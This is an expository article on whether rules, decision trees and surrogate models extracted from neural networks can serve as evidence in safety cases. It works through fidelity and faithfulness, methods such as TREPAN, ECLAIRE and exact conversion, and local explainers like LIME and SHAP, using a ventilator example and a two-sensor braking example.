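# Extracted rules and surrogate models as evidence in safety arguments

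## Rules and surrogates as evidence in a safety argument

Rule extraction is any procedure that turns a trained neural network into something a person can read, such as a list of if-then rules, a decision tree, a finite automaton (a machine that steps between a fixed number of states) or a logical formula. A surrogate is a simpler model built to reproduce a network's outputs, either over all inputs (a global surrogate) or near one input (a local surrogate). Engineers sometimes offer extracted rules or surrogates as evidence that a system containing a neural network is safe, but this evidence is about the rules or the surrogate, while the safety claim is about the network.

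A neural network is a function. It takes a list of numbers, for instance a patient's vital signs, and returns other numbers, for instance the probability that the patient still needs a ventilator. In between stand layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a non-linear function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. A small network with one such layer computes

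$$f(x) = W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the weights and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the constants. Training adjusts all of these numbers, little by little, until the outputs fit a set of examples.

Anyone with the file can read a network's weights, but it is hard to infer behaviour from them, because what one weight does depends on the others and on the input. Take $f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1)$, a network of two units. Each unit's output grows without limit as $x$ grows, yet their difference rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. A reader can work this out on paper for two units, but nobody can do so for millions. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that a network's structure also may not match the features a person would use for the same decision, so it would stay hard to interpret even if someone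 could inspect all of it.

Testing alone may not reveal how a model uses its inputs. McDermid and colleagues trained two networks of different design to predict whether an intensive-care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. On 231 held-out admissions, the networks were right 86.5% and 87.1% of the time. The team then used DeepLIFT, which scores how much each input contributes to the output. Age and gender scored near zero in one network and noticeably higher in the other. This contrast depends on the accuracy of DeepLIFT's scores, and McDermid and colleagues caution against concluding that the network with the near-zero scores is less biased. But a regulator who saw only the test results would have had no reason to ask whether the networks differed in their use of age and gender.

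### The safety case and its diagram

In safety-critical industries, developers often have to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument is a hierarchy in which narrower claims support the top claim, and evidence such as test results or hazard analyses supports the lowest claims.

Many engineers draw the hierarchy in Goal Structuring Notation, which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, defines the shapes in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim. A circle holds a solution, which is a pointer to evidence. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which is a note on how sub-goals support the goal above them. Solid-headed arrows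 run from each claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows lead to the context, such as the hospital and patients that the claim covers. The drawing makes an argument easier to check but, as the Working Group says, does not make it true.

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) drew part of a safety argument diagram for a neural network that predicts when to remove a ventilated patient's breathing tube. The top goal was that the network meets its safety requirement, which is that its predictions are timely. Above each explanation used as evidence, they placed one sub-goal for the claim that the explanation method was a reasonable choice and another for what the result showed.

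Their explanations were not rules, but a rule could also be used in such an argument. Suppose a developer extracts a rule set from the network, and one of the rules is to keep the patient on the ventilator if the sedation score is below −2. (A score of 0 means alert and calm, and negative scores mean sedation.) In the diagram, a circle represents the rule set, and a solid arrow connects it to a rectangle above it containing the claim "The network never predicts readiness for a patient whose sedation score is below −2". The arrow represents the assertion that the evidence is sufficient to establish the claim.

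Here it is not sufficient, because the circle points to a document about a rule set and the claim is about a network. The Working Group calls such jumps "leaps of faith" and recommends adding intermediate goals as stepping stones. This argument needs at least two intermediate goals. The developer has to show that the network agrees with the rule for every heavily sedated patient it will be used on, and that the rule came from the version of the network that the hospital will install. Whether −2 is a medically sensible cut-off is a separate question that belongs higher in the diagram.

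The notation also lets a reviewer draw a dashed arrow to challenge either an item of evidence or the link between evidence and claim. The Working Group remarks that people easily attack valid evidence when they ought to attack the inference from it. Reviewers can easily make this mistake with extracted rules. They can also make the opposite mistake, where they check the rule set, find it clear and medically sensible, and approve the claim without examining the link between the two.

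### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Three properties of a surrogate bear on that arrow, and people often run them together. Accuracy is how often a model's output matches the truth. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the network's, on a stated distribution of inputs. Faithfulness is whether an explanation describes what the network actually computes, beyond matching its outputs. For yes-or-no predictions, with $f$ the network, $g$ the surrogate and $Y$ the truth, the first two are simple probabilities over inputs $X$ from the stated distribution:

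$$\text{accuracy of } g = P(g(X) = Y), \qquad \text{fidelity of } g \text{ to } f = P(g(X) = f(X)).$$

Faithfulness has no such formula, because it concerns how the network arrives at the output.

Each can fail while the other two hold.

*Accuracy.* Burger (2026) points out in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that a surrogate may faithfully reproduce its target's errors, so fidelity and accuracy must be assessed separately. For example, if a network wrongly clears every patient on a certain ventilator mode, a rule set containing "if the patient is on that mode, clear" matches the network's outputs and gives its real reason, but both are wrong about the patients. This failure is useful to a safety engineer because the rules expose the fault. The gap between fidelity and accuracy can also be harder to see. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to networks that predict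 quantities. In several cases, surrogates with high fidelity predicted the truth worse than linear models trained directly on the data. These surrogates had captured most of what the networks did but missed the part that made the networks useful.

*Fidelity.* Suppose the correct decision for each of 100 patients depends on whether one blood reading exceeds 50. The network has learned a cut-off of 45, and the surrogate uses 55. Ten patients have readings between 45 and 50, and another ten have readings between 50 and 55. Each model is therefore right about 90 patients, and the surrogate correctly describes the kind of test the network applies, a single threshold on a single reading. But the two models disagree about 20 patients, twice as many as either gets wrong.

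An extracted rule can match a network's outputs without being faithful to how the network produces them. Suppose that in the hospital's records all heavily sedated patients, and no others, are on one particular ventilator mode. The network's output depends on the mode, but the extracted rule uses sedation. The two agree on every record, and both may be accurate. They differ only under an intervention, which is a deliberate change made to test what causes what. If someone changes the mode but not the sedation score, the network's output changes and the rule's does not. A hospital that later adopts different ventilator settings would make that change unintentionally.

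A similar divergence appears in real models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no reading questions. They measured how well one model's confidence in its answers predicted another's, then deleted sentences from the prompts one at a time and measured how well the resulting shifts in confidence matched. The median squared correlation across pairs of models (where 1 is perfect) was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of the deletions. So models that agreed on the answer often disagreed on which sentences drove it. Part of the agreement on answers was also shallow. For one pair, Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation for answers was 0.66 across all questions, but 0.42 among questions whose true answer was yes and 0.35 among those whose true answer was no. None of these models was built to imitate another,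 so the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on deletions may be a different size for a purpose-built surrogate. But it does show that agreement on outputs is weak evidence of agreement on reasons.

The literature has no settled vocabulary, which matters to anyone reading a safety case. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, uses "output faithfulness" for agreement between the outputs of surrogate and network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, calls a surrogate "faithful" only if it gives exactly the same output as the original on every input in the domain of interest. That is perfect fidelity in the terms used here, a far stronger property than a high fidelity score on a sample.

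How faithful a rule must be to the network depends on what the safety argument claims. If the claim is only about outputs, exact agreement between the rule and the network on every relevant input would be enough, whatever goes on inside the network. Developers usually have agreement on only some inputs and want to infer agreement on the rest, so it helps a great deal to know whether the rule and the network rely on the same things.

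### Replacement, evidence and search

A developer can use an extracted, readable model in one of three ways, each with a very different burden of proof.

The extracted model can replace the network in service. The safety case then has to show that the extracted model is safe and accurate enough, and its fidelity to the old network no longer matters. The extracted model usually performs worse than the network. On the ventilator task, Jia and colleagues scored several models by how well they separated the two classes of patient, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their network scored 0.923, logistic regression 0.827 and a decision tree 0.808. They trained the simpler models on the data rather than extracting them from the network, so the figures only suggest how much performance a switch might lose. They advise preferring an interpretable model wherever it performs about as well as the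 network, which neither simpler model did here.

An analyst can also use the extracted model to look for faults in the network. The analyst finds an odd rule, constructs an input that it covers and runs the network on that input. If the output is wrong, the analyst has a counterexample that is valid even if the extracted rules are inaccurate. Otherwise, the analyst has lost some time. Jia and colleagues used another explanation method in a similar way. They took one patient whom a version of their network had wrongly classified as ready for tube removal, and traced which training records had pushed the prediction towards that error. Three of the 15 most harmful records came from patients whose tube removal had failed, and the team decided to leave such patients out of the training data. Although one test patient is weak evidence for a conclusion about a network, it can reasonably inform a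 decision about what to try next.

In the remaining use, the network stays in service and the extracted model is evidence for a claim about it. This use needs the most justification because nothing in the procedure corrects a bad surrogate. In replacement, engineers examine the same model that runs, and in a search for faults, they check every suspicion against the network itself. When the surrogate is evidence, people examine the surrogate but rely on the network. This substitution is what makes surrogates attractive. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes the benefit as being able to reason with the surrogate directly instead of querying the original. Claims in a safety case also tend to contain words like "never", so rare cases can defeat them. If one patient in 200 is heavily sedated, a surrogate could be wrong about every such patient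 and still agree with the network 99.5% of the time.

Published guidance does not always distinguish between finding a model's weaknesses and predicting its future behaviour. In *Interpretability requirements*, a guidance page from York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, Ward lists both among the benefits of interpretability and allows that an explanation may be an approximate model. An approximate model is good enough for finding weaknesses, but predicting that a network will cause no harm requires knowing where the approximation fails.

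A more general objection, which Jia and colleagues take from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is that an explanation produced after the fact must be wrong somewhere. If it were completely right, one could throw the network away and keep the explanation. Surrogates can still serve as evidence, but a developer who keeps the network because it performs better admits that the surrogate differs from it, and must then show that the differences lie outside the safety claim.

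### Early safety criteria from York

The question predates modern deep learning. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), Kurd and Kelly observed that networks had only advisory roles in safety-related systems, because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for giving them a larger one. Most research presented as helping had improved the networks' performance on test sets. The British military's Defence Standard 00-55 at the time divided the case for software into arguments from testing and arguments from analysis, and networks lacked the arguments from analysis.

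Kurd and Kelly drew their safety argument as a goal diagram. The top goal is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical context. Four criteria support this goal.

| Criterion | Support they suggested |
|---|---|
| The network computes the intended function, or a known part of it | Analysis of its individual units and weights |
| Its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable, and further learning does not spoil answers that were right | Limits on behaviour that come out of hazard analysis |
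| It tolerates faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the specified set (optional, depending on the application) | A separate "gating" network that accepts only data from a validated region |
| It does not produce hazardous outputs, even when the input is bad | Monitors or bounds on the output |

Rule extraction falls under the first criterion. Kurd and Kelly thought decompositional methods, which work from a network's weights and units, could help to show that the network computes the intended function. They thought pedagogical methods, which work only from its inputs and outputs, keep "a black-box perspective" and would not be enough.

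The paper argues for this in a few sentences and reports no experiment, but the reasoning is sound for most networks. A pedagogical method learns about the network only by querying it, as a tester does. The extracted rules look like an analysis of the network but are based on a sample of its behaviour. Readers of a safety case could still confuse the two today. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes kinds of evidence in AI safety cases, including empirical evidence from testing and "mechanistic" evidence that explains a model's behaviour. A rule set from a pedagogical method looks like mechanistic evidence, but without a further check it is only as strong as empirical evidence.

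Whether a method queries a network or looks inside it does not fully determine how strong its evidence is. Queries alone would establish what function a network computes if a developer could try every possible input. That is impractical for the ventilator network, whose 25 inputs have $10^{25}$ combinations at ten values each. Looking inside guarantees nothing if the method simplifies what it finds. Kurd and Kelly saw a version of this problem. They wrote that an ordinary network's behaviour is scattered across its weights, and that analysis would probably need designs in which each parameter has some meaningful description.

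*Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) restated their earlier criteria, added a safety lifecycle and described networks that represent knowledge in interpretable form. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) chose a constrained hybrid of neural network and fuzzy logic whose behaviour an engineer can describe in meaningful expressions. Changing the network in this way made an analytical argument possible. A developer with an ordinary network that is already trained does not have that option, and has to work with rules or a surrogate model extracted from the network. The developer then needs to establish a link between the extracted rules or surrogate and the network before facts about one can support claims about the other.

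## Extracting rules and trees from a trained network

Researchers have been extracting rules from neural networks since 1988. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers that each propose a method, and found that most of the methods suit shallow networks, which have few layers. Pedagogical methods only query the network, while decompositional methods also use its hidden units, which lie between input and output. For a safety argument, this distinction matters less than whether a method guarantees that its rules agree with the network on every input. A few methods do, but most don't, including several that use the hidden units.

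### A braking network with two inputs

Suppose a vehicle has two sensors, each of which gives a hazard reading from 0 to 3. A network with two hidden units takes the readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ and brakes when

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1) > 1.$$

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the usual name for the function $\max(0, z)$.

The first unit is off (its output is zero) when $x_1$ is 1 or less, and on when $x_1$ is greater than 1. The second unit depends on $x_2$ in the same way. This gives four combinations of on and off, called activation patterns. Within each pattern, the braking condition reduces to a simple inequality.

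| Units that are on | Readings | The network brakes when |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $x_1 \le 1$, $x_2 \le 1$ | never, because the sum is 0 |
| First only | $x_1 > 1$, $x_2 \le 1$ | $x_1 > 2$ |
| Second only | $x_1 \le 1$, $x_2 > 1$ | $x_2 > 2$ |
| Both | $x_1 > 1$, $x_2 > 1$ | $x_1 + x_2 > 3$ |

If both units are on and $x_1$ is above 2, then $x_2$ is above 1, so the sum is above 3 and the network brakes. The network therefore brakes whenever $x_1$ is above 2, whatever $x_2$ is, and the same goes for $x_2$. That leaves three rules:

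- brake if $x_1 > 2$;
- brake if $x_2 > 2$;
- brake if both readings exceed 1 and their sum exceeds 3.

Together they match the network on every input, because the four patterns cover all possible readings.

A developer might prefer a simpler tree that brakes only if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is above 2. This tree differs from the network only in the triangle with corners at (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), where both readings are moderately high. For example, when both readings are 1.8, each hidden unit outputs 0.8 and the sum is 1.6, so the network brakes but the tree does not.

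If the readings are spread evenly over the square, moving either cut-off away from 2 makes the tree disagree with the network more often. The tree can't match the network exactly because each test compares a single reading with a number, which produces only horizontal and vertical boundaries, while part of the network's boundary slopes. Adding more tests would produce a staircase along the slope that gets closer with every step but never matches it exactly.

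### Trees grown from queries

TREPAN is an early pedagogical method that researchers still cite. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik start from a trained network and its training data, and grow a decision tree that imitates the network. They first replace the true label of every training example with the network's answer, so that the tree learns to copy the network whether or not the network is right. The algorithm then expands the tree one node at a time, always choosing the node $n$ with the highest value of

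$$f(n) = \mathrm{reach}(n) \times (1 - \mathrm{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the estimated fraction of those on which the tree already agrees with the network.

Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of data lower in the tree, because each test splits the examples into smaller groups. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the way to a node and querying the network for their labels. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each test. It looks for the best test on a single feature and then tries to extend it into an m-of-n test, which an input passes if at least $m$ of $n$ listed conditions hold. For the braking network, the m-of-n test "at least 1 of $x_1 > 2$ and $x_2 > 2$" expresses the whole simple tree in one node.

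A branch stops growing when the network gives nearly all inputs there the same answer. Craven and Shavlik required 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs belonged to one class. The whole tree also stops growing at a size limit, which they set at 15 internal nodes. They tested the method on four tasks, using networks with a single layer of at most 40 hidden units. The trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples.

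The 95% check is the only guarantee in the procedure, and the size limit can stop the tree from growing before every branch has passed it. The check also uses generated inputs. TREPAN draws each feature separately, based on how often its values occur in the training data, so it ignores correlations between features. In the hospital example, where all heavily sedated patients are on one ventilator mode, it would also generate heavily sedated patients on other modes. This could expose a difference between the rule and the network that doesn't show up in the records, but the percentages would no longer apply to the hospital's patients.

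The formula for $f(n)$ also creates a difficulty for safety claims, because a node that one input in 200 reaches can never score above 0.005, even if the tree is wrong about every input there. TREPAN has only 15 nodes, so it will usually use them on common cases.

Pedagogical extraction needs only the network's outputs, so it can be used on networks of any size or design. Researchers also use queries to extract automata from networks that process sequences, or decision policies from networks that control machines.

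Developers still extract rules in this way. In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie trained a network on the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data, which holds 30 measurements for each of 569 cases. They fitted a decision tree to the network's predictions and turned the tree's branches into 14 rules. A second network, trained on diabetes survey data, gave 31 rules. They then pruned the breast cancer set to 4 rules and the diabetes set to 8. On breast cancer, the network was right 94% of the time, the 14 rules 89% and the 4 rules 92%. On diabetes, the network was right 77% of the time, the 31 rules 72% and the 8 rules 73%.

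Fewer rules did better, and one of Alsowail and colleagues' pruning procedures selects for accuracy. It removes rules, recalculates accuracy, and classes a rule as harmful if accuracy rises without it. This is sensible if the rules will replace the network. But a rule that correctly reproduces one of the network's mistakes also lowers accuracy, so the procedure can discard a rule that a safety engineer needs to see. None of the three pruning procedures measures agreement with the original network. Alsowail and colleagues warn that the rules do not represent the network exactly. Their strong guarantee, that no prediction can fall outside the written rules, applies to a new model that they build from the rules.

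### Rules from weights

A decompositional method can start from the weights. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) built networks from a rough set of expert rules, then trained them on examples to get a better set of rules back out. Their tasks came from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene.

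They assume that after training every hidden unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off. A unit then acts like a yes-or-no rule, and comes on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than a threshold. One could find the rule by listing every combination of inputs that exceeds the threshold, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra input. Towell and Shavlik's method, MofN, avoids the search by treating inputs with similar weights as interchangeable:

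1. Group each unit's incoming links by weight.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that make no difference to whether the unit comes on.
4. Retrain the thresholds while holding the weights fixed.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weighted conditions.
6. Simplify the rules, where possible, to the form "if at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions hold".

In one of their examples, a unit has seven incoming links, four with a weight of 1.1 and three with a weight of 6.1. Suppose its threshold is 11. One strong link and all four weak ones add up to only 10.5, while two strong links alone add up to 12.2. The weak links therefore never change the result, and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs". The method's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, whereas the time for a full search grows exponentially.

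The rules in step 5 exactly reproduce the network as altered by steps 1 to 4, which differs from the original. Towell and Shavlik say they cannot limit the kinds of difference between the rules and the original network without copying out every unit and link. They report that, on a task of finding the boundaries between DNA that a cell keeps and DNA that it cuts out, the rules agreed with the network on 95% of the training examples the network got right, but on only 31% of those it got wrong. Someone who used these rules to learn how the network fails would mostly have been misled.

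The on-or-off assumption also doesn't hold for many newer networks. The braking network's hidden units can output anything from 0 to 2, and the decision depends on how far each reading is above 1. The network does not brake when the readings are 1.2 and 1.2, but it does when they are 1.8 and 1.8. Rules that record only whether each unit is on give the same result for both pairs.

### Rules through the layers

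Rules about the last hidden layer of a deep network mean little to a reader until someone restates them in terms of the inputs. Two earlier methods, DeepRED and REM-D, do this by working backwards, replacing each condition on one layer with a set of rules about the layer below. They then expand every combination of these rules, so the running time grows exponentially.

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids the multiplication with an algorithm called ECLAIRE. It runs the training data through the network and records the output of every hidden unit along with the network's final answer. For each hidden layer, it fits a decision tree that predicts the answer from that layer's outputs. The tree gives rules such as "if unit 3 is above 0.2 and unit 7 is below 0.5, brake". For each rule, ECLAIRE then marks which training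 examples satisfy the whole condition and fits a second tree that predicts the mark from the raw inputs. The branches of the second tree go into the final rule set. ECLAIRE classifies a new input by majority vote among the rules that apply to it.

With $d$ hidden layers, $N$ training examples and at most $m$ units in a layer, ECLAIRE's running time grows no faster than $dN^3m$. The guarantee covers only running time. ECLAIRE is classed as decompositional, but it never reads the network's weights. Its only information about the hidden layers is their outputs on the training examples, and it links one layer to another with fitted trees that may be wrong on other inputs. Kurd and Kelly prefer decompositional methods because they analyse the network instead of sampling it, and that reason does not apply to ECLAIRE.

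Looking at the hidden layers can still produce better rules. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made up a task with ten inputs between 0 and 1, in which the right answer is yes if exactly one of the first two inputs is above a half. Neither input is informative alone, so algorithms that choose one test at a time fail. A pedagogical tree fitted to the network's answers produced no rules and agreed with the network 53% of the time, about as often as guessing. ECLAIRE, which uses the hidden layers, produced 87 rules that agreed 91.4% of the time. However, the pedagogical method only relabelled the training data and made no new queries, so the comparison does not show how well TREPAN would have done.

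On real data, ECLAIRE's advantage over the pedagogical tree was often small. The largest network in the study had five hidden layers, of 128, 64, 32, 16 and 8 units, and learned to detect particles from 130,065 examples. ECLAIRE took 49 minutes on a laptop to extract about 1,485 rules, which agreed with the network 94.6% of the time. The pedagogical tree reached 94.1% with 150 rules in under 90 seconds. On letter recognition, which has 26 possible answers, the pedagogical tree did better, at 60.3% against ECLAIRE's 55.7%.

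*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) keeps the hidden layers visible in the extracted rules. Its system writes them in answer set programming, a logic language in which a solver works out what follows from a set of rules. The system first fits a tree that predicts the class from the last hidden layer. Each condition in that tree, such as "unit 0 is at most −0.37", becomes a named statement, and the system fits another tree to predict that statement from the layer below, repeating this down to the inputs. Because the system never combines the rules from different layers, the program grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

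Trieu and Son trained a network with hidden layers of four and two units to output 1 if two binary inputs differ and 0 if they match, using all four possible input pairs. The program extracted from the network has six rules. It outputs 0 if a certain condition on the second hidden layer holds, and 1 otherwise. The condition holds if a unit in the first hidden layer is either low or high, which happens when the inputs are both 0 or both 1. Anyone can check this program completely by trying all four inputs.

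Trieu and Son's larger experiments used networks with ten inputs between 0 and 1 and a single hidden layer. The correct answer depended on two of the inputs in one task, which had also been used to test ECLAIRE, and on three in the other. The table gives the accuracy of the networks and the extracted programs, both measured against the correct answers. Where Trieu and Son report several networks of the same size, the table shows the best.

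| Hidden units | Two-input task: network | Two-input task: program | Three-input task: network | Three-input task: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96.3% | 94.0% | 91.9% | 83.4% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 93.8% | 92.3% | 82.4% |
| 32 | 95.1% | 92.6% | 90.3% | 80.7% |
| 16 | – | – | 90.8% | 82.6% |
| 10 | – | – | 92.1% | 82.8% |

Adding one relevant input widened the gap from about 2 percentage points to about 9. The programs still did far better than decision trees trained directly on the data, which scored 84.4% and 52.3%, so the extraction preserved some of what the networks had learned. But these accuracies don't determine how often a program and its network agree. In the three-input task with 128 units, the network is wrong on 8.1% of inputs and the program on 16.6%, so they could disagree on as few as 8.5% of inputs or as many as 24.7%.

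In the published algorithm, the tree at the top learns from the correct answers in the training data, whereas ECLAIRE uses the network's own answers. When the network gets a training example wrong, the tree still learns from the right answer. This suits a program that will replace the network, but it makes the program worse evidence about the network's errors.

The largest of these networks has 1,537 weights and constants, while large language models have billions. xDNN(ASP), from 2026, does not extend extraction to bigger networks than ECLAIRE handled in 2021, but its program preserves more of the network's structure, and its quality varied less in Trieu and Son's tests. With one network design, ECLAIRE's accuracy ranged from 99.5% on one split of the data to about 65% on another, while xDNN(ASP)'s stayed fairly steady.

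### Exact conversion

The rules worked out above for the braking network are exact because ReLU units have only two modes, on and off. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the computation is only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) turns this into an algorithm called EC-DT, for exact-convertible decision tree. The tree tests whether each hidden unit is on, one unit at a time, layer by layer. Once a branch has determined which first-layer units are on, the sums that enter the second layer are linear functions of the original inputs, so the next tests are linear inequalities too. For the braking network, the tree tests $x_1 > 1$, then $x_2 > 1$, and then the condition in the matching row of the table of activation patterns.

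The resulting tree is built without sampling and gives the same answer as the network on every input. It can do this because its tests may combine several inputs, such as $x_1 + x_2 > 3$. Such a test is easy to read with two inputs, but with the 30 measurements in the breast cancer data, each test could involve a weighted sum of all 30. Nguyen and colleagues also present a second algorithm, Extended C-Net, which learns a tree from the last hidden layer and projects it back to the inputs. Its trees are much more compact but no longer exact.

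*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts a network whose inputs are categories into an exact list of if-then rules. In the paper's example, a network with two hidden units decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). For each unit in the first layer, the algorithm finds which combinations of input values turn the unit on and what linear function it then computes. At the next layer, it combines the rules of the incoming units, drops contradictory combinations such as red and yellow, adds up the linear functions, and finds when the result is positive. It returns two rules for "ripe" (red and medium, or red and big) and "not ripe" for everything else. There are only six kinds of tomato, so a reader can confirm this by hand.

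The restriction to categories is serious for physical systems. Lal and Mithal suggest sorting numerical readings into bins, but then the network must work from the bins too. If the braking network received only "0 to 1", "1 to 2" or "2 to 3" for each sensor, it would have to treat 1.2 and 1.8 alike and could not represent the sloping boundary. The guarantee also holds only for ReLU units. The algorithm accepts sigmoid units, whose outputs rise smoothly from 0 to 1, but it approximates them as on or off.

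The newest exact method is RENTT, which Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*. They extend the conversion and its proofs to convolutional networks, which process images, to recurrent networks, which process sequences, and to any activation function made of straight pieces. Curved functions still need an approximation. They designed the algorithm to use less time and memory than the 2020 method, but report that it may still have scaling problems with more complex networks and data, such as image tasks. They also acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand, so they use them mainly to calculate how much each input matters.

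The obstacle is the number of activation patterns. A network with $n$ ReLU units has up to $2^n$ of them, which is 4 for the braking network and about a million for 20 units. Not all patterns can occur, because the inputs limit the possibilities. For one hidden layer of $n$ units and $k$ inputs, a standard result in geometry puts the maximum at

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}.$$

With two units and two inputs this is again 4. With the 128 units and ten inputs of the largest xDNN(ASP) network, it is about 250 trillion. A trained network may have far fewer patterns than the maximum, but it is hard to find out how many. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, for networks with two or more hidden layers, counting the linear pieces takes time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case. The proof assumes the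 exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems. Listing every piece would also give the count, so listing cannot be fast in the worst case either.

Exact extraction provides the link between rules and network that a safety argument needs, but people often cannot read the resulting rules. A computer can still search a tree with millions of branches for dangerous outputs. But an assessor cannot use such a tree to judge whether the reasons for the network's outputs are sensible, and many developers want rules for that purpose.

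### Networks that are formulas

Another approach is to train a network so that no extraction gap can arise. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses a logic named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true). "Not", "and" and "or" are simple arithmetic:

$$\neg x = 1 - x, \qquad x \otimes y = \max(0,\, x + y - 1), \qquad x \oplus y = \min(1,\, x + y).$$

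A unit that adds its weighted inputs and a constant, then clips the result to between 0 and 1, can compute "and", "or" and "not" exactly. With two inputs and weights of 1, it computes "and" if the constant is −1 and "or" if the constant is 0. Changing an input's weight to −1 and adding 1 to the constant negates that input. If every unit in a network has this form, one can translate the network unit by unit into a logical formula that computes the same function.

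The braking network is close to being such a formula. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the amounts by which the two readings exceed 1, clipped to between 0 and 1. Except for inputs exactly on the boundary, the network brakes when $a_1 \oplus a_2$ equals 1. The simple tree uses the ordinary "or", which needs $a_1$ or $a_2$ to be fully true, whereas the Łukasiewicz "or" adds partial truths together. The tree misses the triangle of inputs where only the Łukasiewicz "or" is fully true.

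Training does not normally produce weights of −1, 0 and 1, and it is hard to push the weights to those values without ruining the network. Leandro compared three ways of doing this on six small public datasets, with between 17 and 111 inputs. Two always produce whole-number weights but tend to leave units that match no logical connective, so the formula is again an approximation. The third, which combines a second-order training method with shortcut connections between layers, can give exact formulas but does not always produce whole-number weights. It did so in all ten runs on one dataset and in none on another.

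Only one formula in all the experiments was exact throughout. It came from MONK-3, an artificial puzzle about robots, uses two of the 17 inputs, and is right 97.2% of the time. The average over ten runs on that puzzle was 71.4%, so a developer would have to train several networks and pick the best. Leandro also presents a formula for diagnosing heart disease that uses 5 of 22 inputs and scores 85.0% on 61 patients. The same paper reports that this training method averaged 60.0% on that dataset over ten runs, with no variation between runs, so the two figures cannot both be right if the formula came from one of those runs.

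Like Kurd and Kelly's constrained fuzzy networks, this approach requires a new network, which at present is likely to be small and less accurate.

### Explanations of single decisions

Some widely used methods explain the network's output for a single input rather than describing the whole network. They use only queries to the network.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the input, obtains the network's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the results. It returns one weight per feature. If the braking network's score is the sum of its two hidden units, then near readings of 1.8 and 1.8 the score is $x_1 + x_2 - 2$, and LIME would return a weight of 1 for each reading. If the altered copies also included readings below 1, where the units are off, the weights would be different. Nguyen and colleagues note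 that LIME's simple model can fit badly in regions where the network is strongly non-linear.

Anchors returns a rule and an estimate of how often the network gives the same answer when the rule's condition holds. At 1.8 and 1.8 it might return "if both readings are above 1.5, the network brakes". This rule holds without exception, because two readings above 1.5 always add up to more than 3. Anchors would not establish that, because it estimates the figure from samples, to a level of confidence that the user sets. The rule does not cover inputs that fail its condition.

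SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. The players are the features, and the payout $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest have some baseline value. The score of feature $i$, out of the full set of features $F$, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

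This is the average change in output from adding feature $i$, over all possible orders of adding the features. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so practical versions usually estimate the sum or exploit the model's structure.

Let the output be 1 for braking and 0 for not braking, and let the baseline for both readings be 0. When both readings are 1.8, the network brakes only with the two together, so whichever reading is added second gets the credit, and each scores one half. When both are 2.5, either reading alone is enough, so whichever is added first gets the credit, and each again scores one half. Both sets of scores are correct, but because they are identical, an engineer could not tell from them whether the vehicle would still brake if one sensor failed.

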